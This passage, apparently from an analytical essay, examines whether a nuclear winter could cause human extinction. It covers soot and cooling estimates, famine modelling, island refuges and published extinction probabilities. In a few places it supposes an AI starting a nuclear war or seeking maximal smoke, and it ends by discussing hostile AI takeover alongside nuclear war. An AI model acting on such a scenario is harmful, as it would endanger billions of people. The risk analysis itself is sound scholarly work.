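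Heavy smoke also clears sooner, because the upper part shades the lower part, which then absorbs less heat and doesn't rise as far. In the 2007 model, 5 Tg of soot took about six years to fall to 37 percent of its starting amount, and 150 Tg took 4.6 years. Dense soot also clumps into larger particles, which fall faster. Coupe and colleagues included this clumping and got 3.5 years for 150 Tg, though the larger particles blocked more light while they remained in the air.

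In *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* (2017), a study of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the geologist Kunio Kaiho and the atmospheric scientist Naga Oshima calculated the cooling from a wider range of soot amounts. They estimated that the world would cool by about 4 degrees with 59 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, 8 degrees with 230 Tg and 11 degrees with 590 Tg. On their curve, going from 150 to 500 Tg would increase the cooling from 6–7 degrees to 10–11 degrees.

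An AI that tripled the smoke would therefore get much less than three times the cooling. But the same curve makes lower soot estimates less reassuring, because cutting the soot by two thirds removes only about half of the cooling. Ruhl argues that larger nuclear wars could be disproportionately more damaging, which is compatible with the climate models because deaths don't have to rise in proportion to cooling. A few extra degrees of cooling could end farming in a place that could otherwise barely sustain it, even though they would matter little where nothing could grow anyway.

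Darkness is a better reason than cold to worry about the upper limit. By the simple rule above, 500 Tg of smoke would let through about 3 percent of normal sunlight. That is more than the 1 percent at which photosynthesis largely stops, but far too little to ripen a crop.

### The asteroid in figures

Comparing these amounts with the asteroid is harder than it sounds, because scientists disagree about what the asteroid put into the air.

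The largest soot estimate in common use comes from the layer left by the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous. In *On transient climate change at the Cretaceous−Paleogene boundary*, Bardeen, Garcia and colleagues simulated the effects of the 15,000 Tg of fine soot that this layer seems to contain. Sunlight fell below 1 percent of normal for almost two years and the land cooled by as much as 28 degrees Celsius, according to *Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, a summary by Bardeen's research centre, NCAR.

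Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, think the soot that changed the climate came from oil-rich rock at the impact site. They cite an estimate of about 70,000 Tg of soot from wildfires but argue that most wildfire soot stays too low in the atmosphere to affect the climate for long. They estimate from chemical traces in the rock that the impact threw up 500 to 2,600 Tg. In a later paper, Kaiho and Oshima treat 1,500 Tg as enough for a mass extinction, with only about 350 Tg of it staying in the stratosphere.

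Other researchers think soot played a smaller part. Senel, Kaskes and colleagues (2023), in *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, attribute the long darkness to powdered rock. ScienceAlert reports that in their simulations the dust could stay in the atmosphere for as long as 15 years, cool the world by 15 degrees and shut down photosynthesis for almost two years. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* argues that sulphur from the vaporised rock, once considered a leading cause, played a smaller role. Nuclear explosions in cities would produce nowhere near as much rock dust.

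| Estimate for the asteroid | Soot | 150 Tg as a share | 500 Tg as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bardeen and colleagues | 15,000 Tg | 1% | 3% |
| Kaiho and colleagues, highest | 2,600 Tg | 6% | 19% |
| Kaiho and colleagues, middle | 1,500 Tg | 10% | 33% |
| Kaiho and colleagues, lowest | 500 Tg | 30% | 100% |

### What RAND's comparison proves

Vermeer, of RAND, claimed in Scientific American that even an AI targeting the most burnable places would make less ash than the asteroid did. In the table, the nuclear figure is below every estimate for the asteroid except the lowest, which it matches only if every warhead works and every city burns completely.

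The claim is less secure for the soot that stays in the atmosphere. Kaiho and Oshima's estimate of 350 Tg is a little more than twice the standard nuclear case of 150 Tg, and they associate a mass extinction with 8 to 10 degrees of cooling, about what Coupe and colleagues found for 150 Tg. If Kaiho and Oshima are right, the worst published nuclear winters are close in severity to the impact winter that killed the dinosaurs.

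A nuclear winter comparable to the asteroid winter would be less alarming than it sounds. Kaiho's group finds the two closer because it models a milder asteroid winter, with enough light for photosynthesis to continue on land and at the sea surface. If Bardeen is right instead, the asteroid winter was truly dark and no nuclear war could approach it. *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* projects that a major nuclear war would roughly double the share of animal species that die out, to between 28 and 31 percent, or as much as 51 percent in the worst case. By comparison, more than 75 percent of species died out after the asteroid impact.

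But none of this shows that humans would survive. The soot and dust from the asteroid were enough to wipe out most species. A smaller amount might still wipe out humans, because a species could die out in a much milder winter if its food failed.

According to Kaiho and colleagues, about 90 percent of freshwater species survived the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, but only 12 percent of land species did. Freshwater food chains could run on dead and rotting matter, while land animals depended on living plants. Humans are more like the land animals because they get most of their food from crops. Unlike the dinosaurs, people can store food or find other kinds, but comparing amounts of soot can't show how much that would help.

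NCAR's summary suggests that heat from falling debris, and the fires it started, may have killed the dinosaurs and other large land animals, while cold and darkness may have done more of the damage at sea. If so, we can learn very little from the dinosaurs' extinction about how much soot a large land animal can survive.

### Larger arsenals

All these limits apply to existing weapons. Shulman warned that a nuclear war could become much more likely to cause extinction if arsenals returned to their Cold War peak of over 70,000 warheads, or grew far beyond it with the help of AI-driven industry.

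Extra warheads soon stop adding much smoke. If each one produced 0.041 Tg, 70,000 would produce almost 2,900 Tg, several times what the world's towns and cities could supply. Most would explode over ground that had already burned. Earlier estimates are consistent with this. *The Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, from the 1980s, describes arsenals of about 24,000 warheads with a total yield of some 12,000 megatons, yet the smoke estimates that Turco and others published in 1990 went no higher than 290 Tg.

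A larger arsenal would mainly make it easier to reach the ceiling on smoke, even if many warheads failed or stayed in storage. Shulman's warning is more serious for blast and fallout, which would cover more of the world with every warhead added.

The maximum amount of smoke could also rise if AI made the economy many times larger, because there might be many times more buildings, vehicles and plastic to burn. Whether that meant more soot would depend on the materials used.

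## How many people would survive the cold and the famine

Most research on food after a full-scale nuclear war uses the standard case of 150 Tg of soot. Burning cities might produce far less, but if people could survive the effects of that much soot, they could also survive the effects of less.

### Ten years of cold

Coupe and colleagues ran this case in a new climate model and compared the results with those of the older NASA model that Robock's team used in 2007. The older model divides the atmosphere into 23 layers up to a height of 80 kilometres, and the newer one into 66 up to 140 kilometres. In both, the soot enters the air over the United States and Russia during one week in mid-May.

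In both models, the world cooled by roughly 9 degrees Celsius at the worst point. The last ice age was about 5 degrees colder than today. Temperatures were lowest about two years after the war, because the oceans lose heat slowly. In the sixth year, the world was still 6 degrees colder than normal. In the newer model, sunlight recovered after about ten years, but temperatures stayed 0.5 to 1 degree below normal for up to 15 years.

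The agreement between the models suggests that the cooling from a given amount of soot doesn't depend on the details of either one.

The cold is worst in the middle of the northern continents, where summers are at least 20 degrees colder than normal for up to three years. In Iowa, the nights begin to freeze within a week of the war, and only one of the next 730 stays above freezing. The growing season, which Coupe and colleagues define as the number of consecutive frost-free days, falls below 50 days across much of the interior of the United States and most of Eastern Europe, and below 25 days everywhere in Russia. They conclude that farmers in the United States and Russia could not grow crops at all in the worst years.

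Nearer the equator, drought may matter as much as cold. Worldwide rainfall was lowest three to four years after the war, when it had fallen by about half. Southern Asia's summer monsoon collapsed, and in the newer model it did not return for at least seven years. A few dry regions, including the deserts of Australia and southern Africa, got more rain than usual.

The Southern Ocean cooled much less than the continents, partly because the winds around Antarctica moved towards the pole and stirred the water less. The countries with the best prospects are therefore mostly in the far south, surrounded by sea.

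### From the weather to the harvest

A 2022 famine study by the Rutgers-Colorado group covers six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. The researchers fed the simulated weather into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They estimated grazing from grass growth and used a separate model for ocean fisheries. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten their stores.

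With 5 Tg of soot, the four crops produced 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. With 47 Tg the loss reached 50 percent, and with 150 Tg it reached about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Fish suffered less than crops, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 percent of the calories people eat, so even a much larger catch would add little food.

The group tried three assumptions about livestock. At 150 Tg, the world's food calories fell by 81 percent if people kept livestock as before, 77 percent if people ate half of the animals' grain and fed them the rest, and 79 percent if people stopped keeping livestock after the first year and ate half of the grain. The choice makes little difference in a severe winter because there is hardly any grain to divide.

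The table gives the group's death tolls for splitting the grain, the option that kills the fewest people, assuming all food trade between countries stops. The famine percentages are out of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010.

| Soot | Killed directly by the weapons | Starved by the end of the second year | Share starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
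| 16 Tg | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |
| 150 Tg, no household food waste | 360 million | 5.1 billion | 76% |

Robock's figure of six billion deaths appears to be the last of these percentages applied to today's population of eight billion.

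### From calories to survivors

The step from food to deaths is simple enough to check by hand. In 2010 the world had 2,855 kilocalories of food per person per day. Households wasted about a fifth of that, leaving roughly 2,280. The group assumes that a person needs 1,911 kilocalories a day to stay alive and keep working, though underweight. If the world pooled its food, then:

share of people who could live = kilocalories eaten per person ÷ 1,911, up to a maximum of 100%

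With 5 Tg of soot, people's food supply rises by 13.5 percent because they eat grain that would have gone to animals. With 150 Tg, it falls by 77.1 percent.

5 Tg: 2,280 × 1.135 ≈ 2,590 kilocalories, enough for everyone

150 Tg: 2,280 × 0.229 ≈ 520 kilocalories, and 520 ÷ 1,911 ≈ 27%

So a world that shared its food could keep everyone alive after the smaller war and about 1.8 billion of the 6.7 billion after the larger one. Without trade, surplus food in one country wouldn't reach the hungry in another, and the group's own figure for survivors of the larger war is 1.4 billion.

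The 255 million deaths in the smaller war result entirely from the assumption that trade stops. Even with no war and a normal harvest, the group calculates that the countries of 2010 could have fed only 94.8 percent of their people without trade, leaving nearly 350 million without food. If everyone shared food, wasted none and ate all the grain now fed to animals, there would be enough for the whole world at 47 Tg, but far too little at 150 Tg, so trade could not prevent a catastrophe in the largest war.

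### Why five billion is not a forecast

If people shared the 520 kilocalories equally, everyone would starve, because even a resting body needs far more. The calculation assumes that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to anyone else. But in real famines, people feed their relatives, hoard, riot, and leave for places where they have heard there is food. A good deal of food would go to people who died anyway, so the study is too optimistic on this point.

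The model is too pessimistic in other ways. It assumes that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same fields, however cold it gets, and that nobody produces food without sunlight. It also counts people killed by the bombs, or by hunger in the first year, as still needing food in the second.

The five billion is therefore the number of people the food supply could not support under these rules. A forecast would also have to predict how farmers, governments and armies would behave.

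The forum essay *That one apocalyptic nuclear famine paper is bunk* calls the researchers "intentionally misleading" for leaving out that people facing starvation would plant hardier crops and clear new land in the tropics. The charge is unfair, because the paper lists these omissions. But the essay is right that farmers would change what they plant, and researchers have since estimated how much this would help.

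### Moving crops and making other food

*Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) used a different crop model and found a similar loss, with output down 85 percent in the worst year at 150 Tg. Changing which crops grow where, with much more rapeseed and other cold-tolerant crops, could roughly double the remaining output, from 15 percent of normal to about 30. This could save billions of lives, but the famine would still be larger than any ever seen, so the essay was wrong to dismiss the study as bunk.

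Until recently, nobody had checked any of these crop models against plants grown in dim, cool conditions. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, grew wheat, potatoes and canola (a kind of rapeseed) in chambers that imitated the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. In tropical conditions, at 18 to 20°C, wheat produced about 60 percent of today's average global yield, and the other two crops seemed to do about as well as normal. In temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which would make the grain very hard to harvest by machine. The crop models don't include this. The experiment was tiny, with three pots of wheat for each watering level in the tropical chamber, but it suggests that the tropics could keep producing food and that the models may overestimate harvests in the north.

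Farmers would also need the right seed quickly. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, a study of maize, found that switching to faster-maturing varieties as temperatures changed could raise production by 10 percent, but warned that there might not be enough seed.

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, went much further and modelled nine changes to the food system. They found that a 150 Tg winter with no trade and no adaptation would leave enough food for only 15 percent of people. The table shows how this improves as measures are added, with each row including those above it. The percentages are shares of the world's minimum food needs, at 2,100 kilocalories per person per day.

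| Measures taken | No food trade | Trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Waste less, and turn most animal feed and biofuel crops into food | 29% | 52% |
| Ration stores for the coldest years, and feed people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Relocate crops and produce food that needs less sunlight or warmth | 68% | 109% |

The foods in the last row include seaweed, sugar that converted paper mills make from wood and straw, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of diets based on such foods, found no life-threatening deficiency as long as people had enough to eat.

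The 109 percent is a best case. Seaweed farms would need about 300 times as much synthetic rope as the world was making in 2016, and simple greenhouses would have to cover 190 million hectares, almost the area of Mexico. The model also assumes that power grids, transport and money still work, and that governments have already spent $30 million to $300 million on preparations. Rivers and colleagues say their percentages are probably upper limits on survival. Most research on such foods comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which exists to promote preparations of this kind, so independent checks would be valuable.

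Trade makes the largest difference in that table, and it is hard to predict. Several countries banned food exports during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, at the start of the pandemic in 2020, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, all far smaller shocks than a nuclear winter. But *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) calls a complete end to trade unlikely, even in a disaster where nothing grows at all. Countries with surplus food would still want fuel, medicine and spare parts. The most plausible outcome is somewhere between the two columns, with some countries trading and many shut out.

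Food stores are one reason why a famine that killed most people would be unlikely to kill everyone. As the population fell, each survivor's share of the remaining food would grow, provided that people could still reach it and had not wasted it. Toon said the world keeps about 60 days of grain, while *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites an estimate of about nine months for food in general. Nine months of food for eight billion people would last a fifth of that number for almost four years, which covers the worst of the cold. However, the amount in storage depends on how recently farmers have harvested, so a war in May, as in the simulations, would come at a bad time for the north.

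### What would make the famine worse

The famine study covers only the effects of soot, not the destruction of refineries, factories and ports. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, losing fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could reduce harvests by up to 70 percent, and part of that reduction would add to the losses from the cold. Deep frost would probably burst or block water pipes across much of the Northern Hemisphere, and sea ice could close several of the world's important ports.

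Suppose, as a pessimistic illustration, that the two losses simply multiply. If the cold leaves enough food for 15 percent of people, and the lack of supplies then removes 70 percent of that food, 4.5 percent could live:

0.15 × 0.3 × 8 billion ≈ 360 million people

This overstates the loss, because crops that are barely growing in the cold benefit less from fertiliser, and grass and fish don't need it. The result is close to the figure of a few hundred million people that Toon recalled from research in the 1980s.

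Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, studied the same combination in more detail and found a less severe outcome. They assumed that industry had collapsed worldwide and that farmers grew winter wheat without fertiliser, using oxen and other working animals. The farmers would eventually grow enough wheat to cover 80 percent of human needs. However, the animals would eat a quarter of it, and without trade much of the rest would not reach the people who needed it, so the harvest would meet only 30 percent of needs. The plan also depends on starving people keeping the oxen alive through the first winter instead of eating them.

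The harm from ozone loss would come later. The soot heats the surrounding stratosphere by more than 100 degrees, which destroys ozone, but the smoke blocks much of the extra ultraviolet light until it thins. The maize study found that the damage would peak six to eight years after the war and reduce annual production by up to a further 7 percent. That would slow the recovery of farming, but it is small compared with the 80 percent loss from the cold at 150 Tg.

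The fighting might also continue. Armies in the field are spread out, so many soldiers would survive the nuclear explosions, and a government still at war would feed them first. It would also take fuel and workers that farms needed, and it might attack its neighbours for their grain. Many civilians who could otherwise have lived would die. Continued fighting would be unlikely to cause extinction, though, because armies need a lot of food, and the war would wind down as they starved.

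### Island refuges

*Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) looked for island countries that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter. The best five were Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, which together have about 35 million people.

The Rutgers-Colorado group also found that Australia would do unusually well. Almost half of its calories would come from wheat if trade stopped, and in the model Australian wheat yields rose or fell only slightly, even at 150 Tg. This result depends heavily on one crop in one model, which used spring wheat to represent all wheat and did not include killing frosts. New Zealand's prospects depend on a wider range of foods. It exports large amounts of milk powder and frozen meat. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure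 food supply*, a study of how the country could feed itself without trade, excluded this stockpile because it would help only temporarily.

A country with enough food could still collapse. Boyd and Wilson warn that New Zealand has a precarious energy supply and can't make many essential parts, and that failures in these systems could cause "rapid societal breakdown".

Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on how places might withstand global disasters, and found Australia resilient to the widest range of them. They conclude that even Australia would need trade and help from other countries. Their ranking partly counts how often each country comes up in the literature, so Australia may rank first partly because researchers write about it often. They also found that social conditions may matter more than the environment. During a volcanic cold spell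 in the sixth century, for example, societies in which more people took part in decisions tended to do better.

Refugees and bombs are the other dangers. The Rutgers-Colorado group expects many hungry people from Asia to try to reach Australia and New Zealand. They would need ships and fuel, which would be scarce, and New Zealand is well over 1,000 kilometres from its nearest large neighbour. All the explosions in the National Academies' scenarios are in the Northern Hemisphere, but Australia hosts American military facilities, so an enemy might attack it too. These dangers could ruin any one of the five countries, but they are much less likely to ruin all five.

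### The smallest population that could last

Conservation biologists have long used a rule of thumb that a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long run. Some now prefer 100 and 1,000. These figures assume an idealised population where everyone has an equal chance of having children. A real population usually has to be several times larger, so a cautious minimum for humans is a few thousand, in line with the 5,000 that some forecasting tournaments use.

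Smaller populations have survived in isolation. In 1790, fewer than 30 people, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and a group of Polynesians, settled Pitcairn Island. Most of the men soon killed one another, but by 1856 the settlers' descendants numbered almost 200. The Aboriginal people of Tasmania, who probably numbered several thousand, lived cut off from the rest of humanity for at least 8,000 years.

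In the worst published result for 150 Tg of soot, only 15 percent of people have enough food. At today's population, that would leave 1.2 billion people alive, which is 240,000 times the cautious minimum of 5,000. The 360 million survivors in the pessimistic illustration would be 72,000 times the minimum. Neither figure accounts for deaths from disease, violence or unfair sharing of food, but New Zealand alone could lose 999 of every 1,000 people and still have about 5,000 left.

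The total number of survivors could be misleading if they were too scattered. Five thousand people in one valley could marry, farm and look after one another's children, but the same number in 250 isolated bands of 20 might die out one band at a time. At least one group would have to stay large enough, or meet others often enough, to sustain itself after the stored food ran out.

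## How low the probability of extinction can be put

If hundreds of millions of people would probably survive even a severe nuclear winter, extinction is unlikely, but published estimates of its probability differ by a factor of more than ten million. They differ partly because some cover one year and others most of a century, and because some assume a war happens while others include the chance that it doesn't.

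### The estimates on one scale

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of nuclear war causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or permanent collapse) by 2120 at 1 in 1,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard such figures as partly guesswork, and points out that Ord meant them only to show the right order of magnitude.

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 people for the chance that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. About half were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the rest were experts in various fields. They tried to persuade one another before giving their final answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that the median estimates for the period to 2100 were 0.074 percent among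 the superforecasters and 0.55 percent among the 13 nuclear experts. It also lists earlier estimates, including 1 percent from a 2008 survey of experts by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and 0.005 percent from Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong in 2015.

Luke Oman, who simulated the 150 Tg winter with Robock in 2007, gave his own figure in an interview, *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012). He put the chance that nobody would survive that winter at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. By far the lowest estimate is Vasco Grilo's 5.93 in a trillion per year, from his 2024 essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*

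The last column of the table spreads each estimate evenly over its period, except for the two that assume a war.

| Who | Estimate | What it covers | Assumes a war? | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 1% | Extinction by 2100 | No | 1 in 9,000 |
| Tournament, nuclear experts | 0.55% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | No | 1 in 14,000 |
| Ord | 0.1% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | No | 1 in 100,000 |
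| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.074% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | No | 1 in 105,000 |
| Shulman | Well below 0.1% | Extinction by 2100 from nuclear weapons alone | No | Well below 1 in 80,000 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 0.005% | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2115 | No | 1 in 2 million |
| Grilo | 5.93 in a trillion | Extinction in a given year from 2025 to 2050 | No | 1 in 170 billion |
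| Ladish | Below 1% | Extinction after a full-scale war | Yes | n/a |
| Oman | 0.001% to 0.01% | Extinction after 150 Tg of soot | Yes | n/a |

Newer forecasts are mostly about war rather than extinction. Open Nuclear Network (2024) published a survey of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. In a RAND assessment of global catastrophes, Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues judge that nuclear war is unlikely to pose a risk of human extinction, but they chose not to focus on probabilities.

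### What the tournament forecasts imply

Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The medians by 2100 were 4 percent for superforecasters and 8 percent for nuclear experts. Dividing the extinction forecasts by these gives a rough chance of extinction once such a disaster has happened:

superforecasters: 0.074 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.9%

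nuclear experts: 0.55 ÷ 8 ≈ 6.9%

These two ratios are about 190 and 690 times the top of Oman's range, even though a war that killed a tenth of humanity could be much milder than the one he had in mind. Because each is a ratio of two medians, neither is anyone's actual forecast.

These probabilities also fit badly with what the participants wrote. According to the tournament's report, which Grilo quotes, most forecasters near the median thought extinction would be "near impossible" even in the worst cases. Someone who believes that shouldn't give extinction a 2 percent chance after a disaster. Grilo suspects that people tend to choose probabilities between 1 and 99 percent for things they don't understand well, which would make forecasts of very rare events too high. That seems a likely explanation here.

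Forecasters also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 10 of the 161 forecasts of nuclear extinction were exactly zero, while the highest amounts to an even chance by 2100. Among the nonzero forecasts, the mean annual risk is 16 times the median.

Past accuracy doesn't show whether superforecasters or experts are more believable on extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Skill at short-range questions is also weak evidence of skill at judging the risk of human extinction, which has never happened.

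### Oman's reasoning

Oman's estimate deserves attention because he had modelled nuclear winter himself. He reasoned that eruptions the size of Toba must have happened many times over tens of millions of years without wiping out our ancestors, so the chance that any one would do so must be small. He expected survivors to live mainly on fish and on whatever they could farm with little or no fuel or fertiliser.

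He thought the outcome would depend on the Southern Hemisphere, where the effects would be milder, and gave a 1 to 5 percent chance that the south would fare materially worse than it did after the Toba eruption. Combined with his overall estimate, this implies that the chance of extinction would be at most about 1 percent even if the south did fare worse.

Oman said that he had never made such an estimate before and could be far off. Two colleagues he consulted said only that the probability was "very close to 0" or "very low". He also warned that the risk would be significantly higher if Toba had nearly wiped out humanity with less cooling than he assumed. The later evidence against a near-extinction removes that worry, but if the cooling was mild where people lived, their survival is weak evidence that people would survive a 150 Tg winter.

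### Grilo's model

Grilo's calculation is much more explicit than the others, so it is easier to check. He begins by multiplying three probabilities:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 553 in a trillion per year

The 1.31 percent is the annual chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war. Grilo derived it from a Metaculus forecast of a 29 percent chance before 2050. It is close to the historical rate of one year with nuclear attacks in the 79 years from 1945 to 2023.

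The 4.22 percent is the chance that the world then produces too little food. Grilo simulated a million wars, taking the number of explosions and the share aimed at cities from Metaculus forecasts. For the soot, he used a range wide enough to cover two estimates that differ by a factor of 68, one based on the Los Alamos studies and the other on the Rutgers-Colorado studies.

He counted food as insufficient above 84 Tg of soot. Beyond that point, as he read the Rutgers-Colorado famine study, the world could not feed everyone even if people shared all food equally, wasted none and ate the animal feed. If trade stopped, shortages would begin at about 10 Tg, so 4.22 percent is too low for that case.

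The remaining one in a million is the chance that a food shortage leads to extinction.

Grilo then brings in past wars. From records of how many combatants died, including from disease and hunger, he estimates the annual chance that any war causes extinction at 0.0636 in a trillion. He combines this with the first result by taking their geometric mean, the square root of the product:

√(553 × 0.0636) ≈ 5.93 in a trillion

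This step alone lowers the estimate 93-fold, and it is hard to justify. If two models are equally believable, the chance of the event is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, here about 277 in a trillion. The two models also don't deserve equal weight, because almost all past wars were fought without nuclear weapons and none darkened the sky for years.

### One in a million

Grilo estimates the annual probability of extinction by multiplying three probabilities, the last of which is the chance that a global famine caused by nuclear war would lead to extinction. Even if such a famine were certain every year, the product would rise only to one in a million, so the last probability matters most in the calculation.

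A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in an average year is about one in a million. Grilo uses this average as the chance that humans would die out if they had too little food.

One reader objected that the average isn't conditional on famine. The same reasoning would give humans, as mammals, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in an ordinary year, which would mean that a nuclear famine adds no risk. Grilo replied that humans today are not in the position of a typical mammal because they produce much more food than they need, and that only a shortage would put them in a similar position.

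Grilo's reply has some merit, since many wild animals do live close to hunger. But a species spends most of its million years in conditions that are ordinary for it, and these don't include a sudden loss of sunlight. The share of species that would die out in a nuclear winter is more relevant. The figures in *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* imply that a major nuclear war would wipe out roughly one animal species in seven. Humans should do far better than that, but the average lifespan of a mammal species doesn't show how much better.

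The one-in-a-million figure also covers only a single year, while a severe nuclear winter lasts about ten. Over all ten years, the risk is 1 in 100,000, the bottom of Oman's range.

Grilo cites Oman in support, arguing that the risk must be lower at 84 Tg than at 150 Tg. But his shortage only begins at 84 Tg, and the worst wars would go well beyond that. Using Oman's range instead of one in a million, and leaving out the past wars, gives an annual risk between 1 in 180 million and 1 in 18 million. That is still very small, but roughly 900 to 9,000 times Grilo's estimate.

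### The argument from model error

Any of these calculations could also be wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility often matters more than the calculated risk itself. A calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The overall chance is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

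Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results had errors. Ladish's blast calculation mistakenly counted the oceans as land.

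A critic of Grilo's essay made a similar argument. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true risk is above 1 in 100,000, the estimate cannot be below

0.1 × 0.00001 = 1 in a million

even if the risk is zero in the other 90 percent of cases. If these are annual risks, the minimum is about 170,000 times Grilo's figure. To keep his figure, he would have to believe that the chance of the risk being so high was less than 1 in 1.7 million.

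Grilo accepted this way of averaging but still expected his estimate to stay astronomically low. He argued that uncertainty doesn't by itself raise a best guess, because the true risk could also be lower than he thinks. He said the human body is complicated too, yet the chance of someone growing ten metres tall is negligible.

Grilo's estimate, however, can be too high by at most 5.93 in a trillion, which would be the error if the true risk were zero. If he has missed something, it could be too low by millions of times that amount. Ord and colleagues make the same point about extremely low estimates in general. The comparison with height doesn't help much either, because there are billions of people to measure and there has never been a nuclear winter. The critic thought making such an estimate was more like predicting an adult human's height after seeing a few thousand monkeys and one human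 infant.

Grilo also observed that for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998 percent of the risk. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a model can omit the main way an event could happen. If a program is meant to print random digits, the probability that it prints 200 zeros in a row comes almost entirely from the chance of a bug, which a calculation that assumes random digits leaves out.

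Still, Grilo is right to question the basis for a 10 percent chance that the annual risk of extinction exceeds 1 in 100,000. On his figures, the annual chance of a nuclear war that leaves the world short of food is about 0.055 percent, so more than 1.8 percent of such wars would have to kill everyone for the risk to be that high. A 10 percent chance of this seems too much, given how many people would probably survive and in how many different places. But even a 1 percent chance would make the annual risk at least 1 in 10 million, about 17,000 times Grilo's figure.

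It may be better to apply the formula directly to the argument that some people would survive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this argument has a serious flaw, such as a harm that every model omits, and a 1 percent chance of extinction if it does. The chance that a war causing worldwide starvation kills everyone is then about 1 in 1,000. If the chance of a serious flaw is only 1 percent, the result is about 1 in 10,000, the top of Oman's range.

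These inputs are judgements, but a result between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is much easier to defend than 1 in a million. Combined with Grilo's 0.055 percent, it implies at most about a 0.004 percent chance of extinction by 2100. By this estimate, the superforecasters' median is nearly 20 times too high, and Grilo's estimate is at least thousands of times too low.

### Ranking nuclear war against AI

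Grilo uses his estimate to argue that donors who want to prevent extinction should focus on AI instead of nuclear war. He puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000 per year, 1.69 million times his figure for nuclear war. He also estimates that the world spends 35 times as much on reducing nuclear risk as on AI safety.

Very little of the 1.69 million comes from evidence about AI. Grilo starts with the mammal lifespan there too, and raises one in a million tenfold as a matter of judgement. For nuclear war he takes the same one in a million, divides it by about 1,800 to allow for the chance that no world-starving war happens, and divides it by another 93 when he brings in past wars:

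10 × 1,800 × 93 ≈ 1.7 million

Without the past wars, and with a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction after a world-starving war, the ratio falls to about 18.

Other estimates also rank AI above nuclear war, but by smaller margins, so the ranking is much more certain than the size of the gap. Ord gives unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the century, 100 times his figure for nuclear war. According to Grilo, the tournament's median annual risk of extinction was 0.0129 percent for AI, about ten times the 0.00128 percent for nuclear weapons.

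All these comparisons treat AI and nuclear war as separate causes, but they aren't separate if an AI starts the war. Some tournament participants included nuclear wars driven by AI in their nuclear forecasts, and others may have counted them in their AI forecasts. Adding the two forecasts could therefore count the same extinction twice.

Suppose an AI kills everyone without nuclear weapons in 90 of 100 possible extinctions, and the other 10 require both a hostile AI and a nuclear war. Preventing AI takeover would prevent all 100, and preventing nuclear war would prevent 10. A forecaster who attributed all 100 to AI would wrongly conclude that preventing nuclear war would not reduce the risk of extinction.

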